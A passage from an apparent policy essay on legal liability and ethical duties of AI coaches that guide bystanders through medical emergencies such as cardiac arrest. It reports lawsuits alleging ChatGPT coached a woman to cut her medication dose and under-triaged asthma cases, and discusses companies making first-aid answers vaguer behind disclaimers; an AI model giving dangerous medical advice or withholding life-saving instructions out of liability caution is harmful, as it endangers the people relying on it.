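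These suits concern advice given over weeks or months, not live coaching. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that by 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, which she regarded as a friend. Someone who uses a coach once for ten minutes has little time to develop that kind of trust. The closest parallel to live coaching is the last day of Nelson's life, when the model allegedly failed to detect that the person it was talking to was dying.

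Two of the plaintiffs' arguments could nevertheless affect coaches. Winters and Wan's parents both accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* report. That accusation fits a personal plan for stopping a prescription drug much better than it fits first aid, which people without a licence give all the time. A coach that keeps to public first aid guidelines should be less open to it.

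Winters also asks the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. This might have helped him, but it would be dangerous when the user is alone with a patient and has no other source of help. A better order would require the chatbot to connect the user to emergency services and keep giving approved first aid steps until a person takes over. His request for an outside safety audit of ChatGPT Health is easier to support, because it under-triaged asthma cases in the test described earlier.

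### Immunity or liability

The case for immunity is that a maker pays for the deaths its coach causes but earns nothing from the lives it saves. Suppose a free coach handles 10,000 cardiac arrests a year, saves 100 people who would otherwise have died, and causes five deaths. If the company pays $2 million in damages for each death, it pays $10 million a year. It may well withdraw the coach, and 95 more people a year would then die. Legislatures seem to have reasoned similarly about automated external defibrillators. ISHN says they presumably granted immunity so that more organisations would buy the devices and more people would use them.

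The same numbers support liability. Suppose $3 million of testing a year would reduce the deaths the coach causes from five to two. A company that is liable for each death would avoid $6 million in damages by testing, while a company with immunity would save nothing and might skip the tests. But the liable company would still pay $7 million a year for testing and damages on a free product, so it might withdraw the coach instead.

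A large AI company would probably withdraw by making its chatbot's existing first aid answers vaguer, which is easier than closing a product. Song and colleagues warn that liability constraints may lead commercial models to put generic disclaimers ahead of life-saving instructions. Families would seldom sue over a vague answer, because it is hard to prove that a clearer one would have saved someone.

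Liability is also weaker in practice than in the example, because the five families would have to prove that the coach caused those deaths, and for most cardiac arrests they couldn't. Lawsuits alone therefore can't make developers test enough. Full immunity still seems unwise, because it would remove the pressure lawsuits do create before anyone has tested a coach with real callers.

### Protection with conditions

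Defibrillator laws offer a compromise by requiring less of a frightened rescuer than of the organisation that acquired the device and had time to prepare. *A Summary of Public Access Defibrillation Laws, United States, 2010* reports that, among the 50 states and Washington, DC, 41 jurisdictions protected untrained rescuers who acted in good faith as a prudent person would. Seven others added conditions such as calling 911, and three required CPR training. Twenty jurisdictions gave outright protection to whoever had acquired the device, and 24 protected them only if they met requirements such as maintaining it.

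A similar law for AI coaches could protect the layperson without conditions, short of gross negligence. It could protect developers and deployers from claims over ordinary mistakes if they

- pass an independent test with simulated callers, and repeat it after every change to the model or script;
- use a current protocol for the caller's country;
- connect the caller to emergency services whenever that is possible;
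- keep records and report dangerous instructions to a regulator.

The hotel chain would lose its protection because it changed the question without repeating the test. A coach would need broader tests than an AED, because an AED takes its own measurements while a coach depends on what a frightened person tells it.

Song and colleagues propose keeping a licensed physician in charge during real emergencies, which might shift liability for a bad decision from the technology company to the physician. That would be fair only if the physician had time to hear the call and intervene. A doctor supervising 30 conversations at once would take the blame without any real control. The arrangement also can't help callers who have no doctor on the line, and they need the coach most.

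*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* discusses collective responsibility, in which the parties involved share liability. A family would then not have to work out whether the developer, the deployer or the dispatch service made the fatal mistake. But if each party always paid the same share, careless parties would pay no more than careful ones. To avoid this, the group could compensate the family first, then divide the cost according to what each party controlled, as in the hotel table.

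### What the coach owes the helper

The coach is asking the helper to do something difficult and sometimes traumatic. The helper may refuse or stop, so the coach should never invent a legal duty or threaten blame to keep them going. Some countries, including Germany and France, do require people to help in an emergency, but not at serious risk to themselves.

This limits the coach's use of the commanding wording that works best in emergency calls. "We are going to do CPR" is honest persuasion as long as the helper can still say no. After a refusal, the coach can address the reason and ask once more. If the helper refuses again, the coach should offer something easier, such as unlocking the door or finding a neighbour. If the helper stops because they are exhausted or in danger, the coach should say that stopping is all right.

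The helper should also know that the coach is an AI. The coach can say "I'm an AI coach" in less than two seconds, and the screen can show it too. The coach must not pass itself off as a dispatcher or a nurse, because a helper who thinks she is already talking to 911 may not call it. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional.

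A long disclaimer is less useful because it takes time and can shift blame. If the coach says "you use these instructions at your own risk," it is asking someone to accept legal responsibility while a relative is dying, when they can't consider it or realistically refuse. Courts and regulators should give no credit for warnings the coach reads out during the emergency.

#### Records

Without records, nobody could work out what happened in the hotel. The log should contain the audio, the time of each instruction, the versions of the model and protocol, any edits by the deployer, and what the coach told the dispatcher. The developer may have reason to lose the log, so it shouldn't hold the only copy. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is rather short, because a family may need longer before it can bear to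 ask questions.

Such a log also records a stranger's medical emergency and the helper's worst moments, including any hesitation. Only the patient or family, the helper, and the people investigating the call should have access to it. If a company could use the recording to argue that the helper was too slow, people would have good reason not to use the coach.

#### After a death

If an AI coach disconnects when the ambulance crew arrives, the helper has to deal with what happened alone. Before disconnecting, the coach can say that the crew has taken over and that someone will call the next day. The deployer should arrange and pay for a trained person to make that call, much as crisis lines do. There seems to be no research yet on what helps people after an AI has coached them through an emergency in which someone died. The person calling should avoid promising that nothing could have been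 done, because the log may show otherwise. They can truthfully say that most people whose hearts stop die even with good CPR, which may help more.

If the review finds a mistake, the company should tell the helper, even if its lawyers advise saying nothing. The wife in the hotel case remembers only that the coach asked whether her husband was breathing and that she said yes. Unless someone tells her that the coach asked the wrong question, she may believe for years that her answer killed him.
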